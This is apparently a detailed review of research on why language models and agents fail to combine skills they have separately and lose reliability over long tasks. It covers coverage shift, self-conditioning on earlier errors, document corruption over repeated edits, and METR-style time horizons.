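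Alazraki and colleagues also tested the models on problems that combine two steps of the same kind. Combining two arithmetic steps lowered accuracy by less than one point. For two factual steps, models solved both parts separately 53% of the time and the combination 52% of the time. Khandelwal and Pavlick found large gaps on factual questions, but the AgentCoMa models could write out their reasoning, which may explain the difference.

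Question length explains part of the loss in small models but very little in large ones. Padding the choice questions with the numbers from the combined version lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 81% to 63%, still far above its 33% on the combined questions. Llama 3.3 70B lost only two points. Asking models to pose and answer their own sub-questions reduced the average difference only from 29 points to 27.

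Alazraki and colleagues suspect that models treat the combined question as pure arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons most relevant to the combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic and by 3% with those for the choice. They examined only two models this way, and the overlap is a correlation that doesn't establish the cause.

Testing a skill separately also reveals which skill the model needs to use. The question "Which of these floors can be mopped?" makes it clear that the model has to choose. If a question instead gives the dimensions of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how many square metres the cleaner will mop, the model has to notice for itself that the carpet doesn't count. The invoice agent has the same difficulty with the contract amendment. It may apply an amendment correctly whenever someone gives it one, but fail to look for one during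 the job.

### Training on single operations and on sequences

Tests of finished models can't show how a gap arose, because the tester seldom knows what the model was trained on. He, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the training in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They describe each task as a dependency graph, where each node is one use of a skill and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first node's output is an input to the second.

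Most of their tasks consist of inserting and deleting items in five data structures (ways of organising data, such as lists and trees). In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed version, the model must then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. A mistake in any of the three operations will usually make the final list wrong.

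The graphs have three levels of difficulty:

- A single-skill chain repeats one operation, such as insertion. The model has to stay correct over many steps.
- A multi-skill chain mixes insertions and deletions. The model also has to switch between skills and apply each one to whatever the other has left behind.
- A branch-merge graph divides the work and later joins the results. In the test task, the model repeatedly halves a list of numbers, summarises the pieces and merges the summaries of neighbouring pieces. Each merge needs two earlier results, one of which may be far back in the model's working.

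The invoice job is a branch-merge task, because the decision on what to dispute needs both the invoice figures and the contract price.

He and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers to each problem, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Only a correct final answer earned a reward. For each type of task, they trained one copy on single operations and another on composed tasks. They trained both for 30 rounds of 128 problems at lengths from 5 to 10, then tested them at lengths up to 30. Length is the number of items in the starting structure and, in the insertion and deletion chains, also the number of operations.

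| Composed task | After practice on single operations | After practice on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Marginal gain over the untrained model | Clear gain |
| Multi-skill chain | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Branch-merge graph | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero as length grows | Much better, but still a steep fall with length |

Transfer was much better in the other direction. Models that had practised composed tasks generally kept or improved their accuracy on single operations. Those that had practised multi-skill chains did about as well on single operations as models that had practised only single operations. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains with two other small models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

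Switching between skills seems to be difficult in itself. When He and colleagues sorted the multi-skill tasks by the number of switches between insertion and deletion, the accuracy of the model that had practised single operations stayed close to the untrained model's as the switches increased. It had practised both operations, but never switching from one to the other. Weak component skills are an even less likely explanation for the branch-merge results, because every version of the model scored near the maximum on the single operations.

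The product rule already predicts a steep fall with length. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more informative because both models were tested on the same lengths. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the models trained on the same number of problems and a chain of five to ten operations contains several times as much practice as a single operation. More practice can't be the whole explanation, since the two models were about equally good at single operations after training on multi-skill chains.

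The study also can't show how much each step's reliability fell inside a sequence, because He and colleagues mostly scored only the final answer. In preliminary trials, asking the model to report intermediate states made its final answers worse.

### Accumulated error and coverage shift

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an upper bound on the chance that a model fails a composed task of T operations:

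P(failure) ≤ C_T(q) × ε_atom.

The term ε_atom is the model's average error rate on single operations, drawn in the proportions q in which they appear in its training. A situation, written c, consists of the operations that are ready to be done next and their inputs, and q(c) is its share of the single-operation examples. The remaining term, the coverage factor, compares those shares with what happens in a composed task:

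C_T(q) = the largest value, over all situations c, of [μ₁(c) + μ₂(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c).

Here μ_t(c) is the chance that situation c comes up at step t, given no mistakes so far. The sum in the numerator is therefore roughly the number of times that situation comes up in an error-free run.

The proof assumes that a run with no mistakes gives the right answer, so every failed run must contain a first mistake. The chance that the first mistake falls at step t is at most the error rate at step t among runs that are still correct. Adding these rates over all T steps gives an upper bound on the chance of failure. This sum weights each situation by how often composed tasks produce it, whereas ε_atom weights it by how often it appears in training. C_T(q) is the largest ratio of the first weight to the second.

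Writing the coverage factor as T × (C_T(q)/T) separates its two effects. The T accounts for accumulated error, which comes from having many chances to go wrong. The ratio C_T(q)/T measures coverage shift, the difference between the situations a skill was trained or tested on and those that arise inside a longer task. The ratio is 1 if the training contains every situation in exactly the proportions that composed tasks produce, and larger otherwise.

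If a task has ten operations and the model errs on 1% of its single-operation examples, the bound on failure with perfect coverage is 10%, close to the 9.6% that the product rule gives for independent steps. Now suppose every task includes one insertion into a tree that a deletion has just rearranged, and such insertions make up 1% of the training examples. A model that gets all of these insertions wrong and everything else right still has an error rate of 1%, but it fails every composed task. The coverage ratio here is 1/0.01, or 100, so the bound is 100%.

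The bound shows only that good results on single operations don't guarantee good results on sequences, not that transfer must fail. He and colleagues infer poor coverage from the pattern of results rather than measuring C_T(q). Two of the bound's assumptions also limit how far it applies.

One assumption behind the bound is that the model errs equally often in a given situation, whether it meets that situation alone or deep inside a longer task. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee optimistic, because placing an operation inside a longer problem may itself cause errors. The bound counts any run with a mistake as a possible failure, so it does not need to model what happens after the mistake, including self-conditioning (a model's tendency to make more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors).

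The other assumption is that every situation in the composed task also appears in the single-operation training. This can fail in a branch-merge graph, where several different operations may be ready at once and the model must choose among them. Single-operation problems never require this choice, so even a model that scores perfectly on them could have any error rate when it has to choose.

Similar reasoning appeared earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a learner with error rate ε in the expert's situations can accumulate extra loss in proportion to T²ε over T steps. One mistake may take it into a situation the expert never met, and it may then err at every remaining step. The bound from He and colleagues grows only in proportion to T when coverage is perfect,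 because a task can fail only once, however many errors follow. In imitation learning, the learner's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations, whereas a model trained on single operations can meet them even in a run without errors.

Transfer from sequences to single operations avoids the factor T. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the task, a model's error rate on first operations can't exceed its failure rate on whole tasks. A model that completes 95% of its sequences therefore gets at most 5% of their first operations wrong, and each first operation is a single-operation problem. This guarantee applies to other single-operation tests only as far as they resemble those first operations.

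### From data structures to tool calls

To test whether the asymmetry extends to tasks closer to an agent's work, He and colleagues ran a pilot on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a request into calls to software functions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed a single call and another on 300 that needed several. The copy trained on single calls did poorly on requests that needed several, while the other did well on both kinds.

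The result is limited evidence about agents because the model had to write all its calls in one reply, for example a weather query for each of several cities, without seeing the result of any call. It did not have to use the output of one call in the next, which is what makes composed tasks difficult in the data-structure experiments. A model rewarded only for single calls might also have simply learned to stop after one. Each of the three test categories had only 100 requests.

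Training on data-structure tasks also carried over only partly when the wording changed. He and colleagues rewrote the tree problems as patients booking clinic appointments and the graph problems as journeys between planets. Training on the formal versions improved accuracy on these stories only modestly. Training on simpler structures likewise gave only small gains on related ones that needed an operation the model hadn't practised. Practice in composing operations therefore did not produce a general ability to organise unfamiliar work, at least in a model of this size after a short period of training.

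### Can training teach composition?

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main contrary evidence. According to He and colleagues, it shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model nested compositions of functions that transform strings of text, in which the model applies one function to the output of another, such as reversing a word and then doubling the result. This counts against any claim that language models cannot learn to compose. It is compatible with the asymmetry, since He and colleagues' models also improved at composed tasks when trained on them.

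Studies disagree about what a model needs before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer fed the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to combine skills once it has each one.

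The difference may depend on whether the model ever succeeds by chance. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that earn a reward, so a model that fails every long chain has nothing to learn from. Two-part examples could raise its success rate above zero, giving it some correct answers to learn from. If so, the two findings need not conflict, because a strong model, or one working with easy functions, would sometimes succeed without any preparation. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

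Training models on separate skills has also given disappointing results in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on each skill in a pair, leaving out every problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a solution required the two together. Some of the training carried over to combined problems when the skills were conceptually close.

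According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), an earlier experiment trained models from scratch on an artificial network of facts and found that they could chain the facts they had learned about an entity only if that entity had appeared in chained examples during training. Coverage shift would also predict this result.

A related effect occurs without any training, when a prompt contains worked examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 open models examples of two simple word tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, together with examples of both at once. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the separate tasks generally made the models worse at the combination. When the number of examples per task rose from 2 to 30, the accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter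 model fell by 7.5%. The models often performed just one of the two tasks, apparently copying whichever kind of example was most common. Most of the 12 models are old, so current ones may make this mistake less often. However, the instructions for a real agent can similarly include an example for each tool but none that shows the tools being used together.

### Newer models

Evidence about the leading models of 2026 is incomplete. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, a post from January 2026, tested models that had to answer immediately, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5. The models already knew the individual facts,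 so the scores suggest a substantial gap between knowing facts and combining them. Both companies have since released stronger models, and an agent can normally write out its working before it answers.

Alazraki and colleagues ran a preliminary test on eight closed models from OpenAI and Google, which wrote out their reasoning. None scored above 72% on the combined questions. One model got 94% of the choices and 98% of the sums right separately, but scored only 67% when it had to do both. The OpenAI results come from only 60 questions, and the test does not cover models the two companies released in the second half of 2026.

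*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found smaller losses on questions that draw on facts in different languages. In up to 18% of cases, models answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues gave models far more help in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (September 2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate goals, then tested six models, up to the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, on each goal separately and on the full problem. If a model failed the full problem, they gave it the list of goals, and finally the correct answer to every goal as well. Depending on the model, in 33–48% of the problems it could reach each goal separately but never solved the full problem, even with all the intermediate answers. Excluding problems that a separate AI review had flagged as grading errors, the range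 was 24–37%.

These percentages describe a selected set of problems. Wang, Ma and colleagues kept only those that a small Qwen model had failed in eight direct attempts, even though it could reach each tested goal at least once. The pass mark is also lenient, because a model with a 30% chance of reaching a goal on each attempt would reach it at least once in eight independent attempts 94% of the time.

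The separate tests also left out the final step, which turns the intermediate answers into the solution, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. That step may be the hardest part. A model that fails even when given all the intermediate answers may be unable to do it at all, as may have been the case for the small model Qwen3-8B on one problem. Qwen3-8B reached both goals in all eight attempts, but when given both answers it still failed to solve the problem eight times out of eight. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved the same problem six times out of eight with the same help.

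Scores on complete jobs can't show whether the newest models fail to combine skills that they can use separately. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's score on Garre and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks doesn't show how often the model could have met each demand separately.

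## Experiments on longer chains and earlier errors

A model that can do every operation in a job, and can switch between them, may still fail because the job is long. To isolate the effect of length, researchers keep the skill the same and vary the number of steps or the record of earlier steps that the model sees. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the success rate over n steps would be pⁿ, where p is the success rate for a single step. In most of these experiments success falls faster than that, because the error rate rises during a run or with its length, but in one large experiment it falls more slowly.

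### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested only execution, meaning carrying out a settled plan. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn (one message and one reply), the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total is 57 and "doubt" is paired with −64, the correct reply is −7. The list supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the order of the words supplied the plan.

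They scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of replies that correctly update the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that reports 60 instead of 57, and then −4 after "doubt", gets the second turn right. Without turn accuracy, one early mistake would make every later reply look like a new error.

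The main test used Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce the same result.

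The decline comes from keeping a running total up to date while doing something else. Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so neither skill explains the decline. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly, and it fell much more when they also had to look the numbers up.

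### False answers in the record

Turn accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was the same length in every version, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

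Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. It fell further as the researchers added more false replies to the record. This second effect is self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a string of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. They did not test that explanation. But because they set the error rate themselves, the experiment does establish that earlier errors cause later ones. Hard tasks can't explain the link here, though they might explain it for GPT-4's failed code edits.

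Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier replies were correct, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of false earlier replies rose.

Reasoning before answering made more difference than model size. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or the harness may help by deleting their reasoning after each turn. Ordinary Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning remained susceptible to earlier errors, but their earlier reasoning stayed in the record, so this comparison doesn't separate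 the two explanations.

A model that doesn't self-condition may still leave its earlier errors uncorrected. Turn accuracy counts a turn as correct if the model adds correctly to a wrong total, even though the total stays wrong. Similarly, an invoice agent that doesn't self-condition could correctly multiply the outdated price of €3.70 by 400 and still overpay.

Self-conditioning also seems to occur outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because the researchers looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes and acknowledge that whether a step is correct is often a matter of opinion.

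### Long chains from small gains

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add within a single reply. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six without written reasoning. For models that reasoned first, the researchers searched for the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce the same result.

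| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These models are all from 2025, and the step counts are approximate. An earlier version of the paper, which Kellogg (2025) quoted in a September thread, reported over 1,000 steps for GPT-5 and 200 for DeepSeek-R1. The revised version reports just over 100 for R1.

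The large differences in length come from very small differences in accuracy. If every step succeeds with probability p, the longest chain that a model completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success and p close to one, H is approximately 0.69/(1 − p). Its derivative is approximately 0.69/(1 − p)², so the same gain in accuracy adds more steps the closer p is to one. Raising p from 90% to 91% lengthens the chain from 6.6 steps to 7.3, and raising it from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 to 69. Raising it from 99.8% to 99.9%, a tenth of a percentage point, adds about 350 steps.

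A test of single steps would barely show such a gain. At the implied rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about two errors in a thousand separate additions and GPT-5 would usually make none, so the two would look almost equally good. Yet GPT-5 can sum a list 18 times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is this apparent levelling off of progress on short tests, which can occur while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

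The multi-turn experiments contradict the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. If the error rate climbs during a run, halving it at every step less than doubles the length of the chain a model can complete. Adding up a list is unusual because a model could in principle do much of the work in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, in which each product depends on the one before. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped substantially.

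### Is the decline geometric?

Mittal (2026) claims in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that success follows a "geometric law", which is another name for pⁿ. The paper is a single-author preprint, whereas *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Mittal's paper deserves a close look because its own data contradict the claim.

Mittal used a program to generate four kinds of artificial task and check the results. The agent had to track several account balances, track a variable through a series of reassignments, apply a series of edits to a short string, or follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. The tasks had between 2 and 32 steps. The nine models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards, such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, so their absolute scores are a poor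 guide to how current agents perform.

The argument for the law is that a geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The comparison did not include a curve with a smoothly rising error rate, so it could not have detected one.

The hidden-chain task allows a more direct check. If the law holds, success at 16 steps should be the square of success at 8. These are the results for the three largest models, in per cent:

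| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, if geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 | 45 |

All three fell well short of the prediction. Every success rate published for this task is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests that each entry is based on only 15 runs. Chance could explain DeepSeek-V3's shortfall but is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5's.

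Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and takes this as evidence that the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far) rises during a run. A geometric law requires a constant hazard rate, so the two findings can't both hold exactly. But the drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because one wrong account balance makes later balances wrong even if the agent handles every later operation correctly. If those balances count as errors, average accuracy falls during a run even when the hazard rate is constant. Turn accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, avoids this problem, but Mittal doesn't explain how the study scores a step that follows a mistake. The hidden-chain results are better evidence that the decline is steeper than geometric.

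The preprint's forecasts for other benchmarks cannot be trusted. They start from an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and give a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. But multiplying 0.61 across the steps gives 0.02 for 8 steps and practically zero for 100. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models might produce numbers like the published ones, but then no single reliability would determine the result, which contradicts the paper's main claim.

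### Number of steps or length of context

Longer tasks usually produce longer records, so errors caused by the number of steps are easily blamed on the length of the text. Chen and colleagues treat the two as independent. The number of steps depends on the task, while the amount of text a model can take in depends on the model, and a harness can fit a long task into a short context by summarising or discarding earlier work.

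Mittal presented the same operations in three ways and measured how much the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled. With one instruction per turn and the full history, the odds fell by about 36%. With a shortened history and a carried-over summary of the current state, they fell by 50%. With every instruction in a single message, they fell by 33%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first result, although success was lower from the start. Mittal concludes that the decline depends on the number of steps and that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire.

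The experiment with the shortened history does not isolate the effect of length, because shortening the history also removed information. The agent then had to rely on the carried-over state, where a mistake could be impossible to trace. Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar change. Gemma 3 kept an accurate total for longer when they showed it only its most recent turns.

The difference between the tasks probably explains the disagreement. In the running-total task, the model needs only the latest total and the word list, so older turns can contribute only mistakes. Other tasks need old information, such as an account balance that last changed twenty turns ago. In the invoice job, dropping old messages might remove a false price or the contract amendment that shows the price is false.

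Context limits can't explain why strong models fail on short sequences. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tested models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process at least roughly 100,000 tokens, but their accuracy collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 items. One task was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Each replacement is independent of the others, so the steeper-than-exponential decline can occur even without a running total to maintain. These curves relate success to the length of the whole string, so they don't show whether the models made more errors towards the end or handled every letter worse when the string was long.

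### Editing a document and changing it back

An early mistake can also persist in the work itself. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this with reversible edits in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a Microsoft study. In one case, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer. A scoring program for each type of document compares the contents and ignores the wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

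Laban and colleagues used real documents from 52 fields and put each through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session in which the model saw the current files and some unrelated ones, but none of the earlier conversation. An error could therefore affect later steps only through the document.

The 19 models lost half of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, 80.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT-5.4 with 71.5%. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98%, the threshold the researchers set for trusting a model with such work, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is usually harder to notice.

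Scores dropped suddenly in single runs, although the averages suggest a steady decline. A model would complete several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 points or more in one. These critical failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss in every model, and the better models had them later and less often.

GPT-5.4 became less likely to have a first critical failure as the round trips went on, whereas self-conditioning would make later failures more likely. It had a critical failure on the first trip in 13.9% of runs. If every trip had carried that risk independently, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth trip, but only 55.2% did. Among runs that had not yet had one, the rate fell to about 5% on each of the last three trips. The model had no memory of earlier trips, so it can't have learned from them. More likely, the hardest documents failed early, which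 left the easier ones. Most documents also came with fewer than ten different edits, so the later trips repeated edits that the model had already completed without a critical failure.

The damage slowed in longer runs but didn't stop. After 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score was below 60%. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two interactions, but 48% and 64% after 20. Unrelated files and longer documents had little effect on GPT-5.4's score at first but a larger one later. Removing the unrelated files raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered it by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20.

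Four GPT models also did the edits with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. They scored six points lower on average than without tools, and GPT-5.4 scored three points lower. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this simple harness doesn't represent commercial products, which can add checks and specialised tools. It also calls the benchmark a stress test that measures how well a document's content survives, not whether users get their work done. Those are fair limits on the headline figures. A company that reviews each edit would catch many of the errors before the next edit.

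### Breaking points in different settings

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on lengthened tasks in four settings closer to an agent's ordinary work: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. For operating systems and databases, they inserted further necessary steps, such as permission checks. For websites and the robot, they joined separate tasks into one.

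Success generally stayed level or fell gently over the first added sub-tasks, then dropped sharply. A constant success rate per sub-task would produce the largest drop at the beginning, so this pattern also departs from pⁿ. Web agents' success collapsed after very few additions, while agents working with operating systems and databases remained successful for longer. The robot's success fell steeply almost at once.

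These breaking points can't be ranked because a sub-task involves a different amount of work in each setting. Finding and buying a pair of headphones online takes at least eight actions, while a permission check may take one. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe length as the main variable, since each level kept the tasks of the level below and added longer ones. But longer tasks usually also bring new operations and more switching between them, which Sinha and colleagues had excluded. The shape of the curve may also depend on how many long tasks each level added to the easier ones.

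The study also used a language model to label the failed runs by cause. As tasks got longer, the model attributed a larger share of failures to bad planning and to instructions that the agent had stopped following. Its labels agreed well with one person's on a sample of 40 runs.

### Newer models

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that self-conditioning is still a problem, although the Qwen3 results might suggest that reasoning before answering, as the leading models of 2026 generally do, has solved it. They gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems and then asked for a new attempt. Accuracy was 10–20% lower than without the failed attempts, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the earlier mistakes. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. The results may differ from those for Qwen3 because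 a failed solution contains a line of argument that the model can follow again, whereas a wrong total is only a number.

Susceptibility to earlier errors varies between models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested spatial-reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without two earlier wrong answers in the record. For GPT-4.1, success on a problem without the wrong answers hardly predicted success with them (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than Sonnet 4.6. These correlations measure whether the same problems stay easy, but not how far accuracy falls.

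Models can also get past an error in their own reasoning, at least on questions they can already answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that altered one step in a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then made the model continue from there. The model ignored the error and still answered correctly in 45.3% of cases, openly corrected it in 26.9%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%. A simpler classification of the answers put the last figure at 43.0%.

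Newer models make fewer errors. In the document experiment, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months after the GPT-4o version that Laban and colleagues tested. There is much less evidence that the remaining errors have become independent. On long sequences, the performance of GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both reason before answering, still declined faster than any constant error rate allows.

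## Success rates by task length and across repeated runs

Sinha and colleagues controlled every step of their experiments, but their task, adding up numbers attached to a list of words, has little practical use. Benchmarks use more realistic tasks, but these differ in many ways besides length, and each run usually gets a single pass or fail. Researchers have still tried to infer from these results whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. They have also run the same tasks several times to measure how much the outcome depends on chance.

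### How METR fits success to human time

The suite that METR used before November 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them related to software, in 79 families of similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR turns the results into a time horizon. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each task, and a program scores their work. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

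The agent then attempts each task several times with the same instructions and the same scoring program. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task with human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives a success rate of one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.8, each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by about 1.7. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/b, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and less if b is smaller. METR gives each task in a large family less weight because an agent's results on similar tasks tend to be correlated.

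METR treats each human time as exact, which is a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with code written mostly by AI. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The trend is much more secure than the horizon lengths themselves, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

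The time a task takes a human is also an inconsistent measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

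### Recent horizons

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted METR's curve to METR's public records of individual runs. The 80% horizons below follow from Zhao's estimates of h and b.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 41 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 52 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes |
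| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 2.1 hours |

Zhao's procedure differs from METR's, so the figures may differ from METR's and the ranking is uncertain. For example, GPT-5.2 is far ahead of the later GPT-5.3-Codex.

Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.5 and the 80% horizon by only 1.7 if each model has its own value of b. If all models share a single value, both horizons grow by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single value predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. The difference in growth is therefore weak evidence that agents are learning to do long tasks sometimes without learning to do shorter ones dependably.

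METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the task length presumably refers to the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had estimated that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that progress might have sped up since 2024.

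A horizon of a working week is longer than any task in the earlier suite, where the longest took people about 30 hours. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has also noted that its original tasks may differ from real work in that a program can score all of them, no other agents take part, and limits on resources are lax. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) repeats these points.

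The new suite includes some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. A horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to performance on steps such as deciding which invoice items to dispute.

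### A half-life for agents

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. He assumed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of human time. Success then falls exponentially:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

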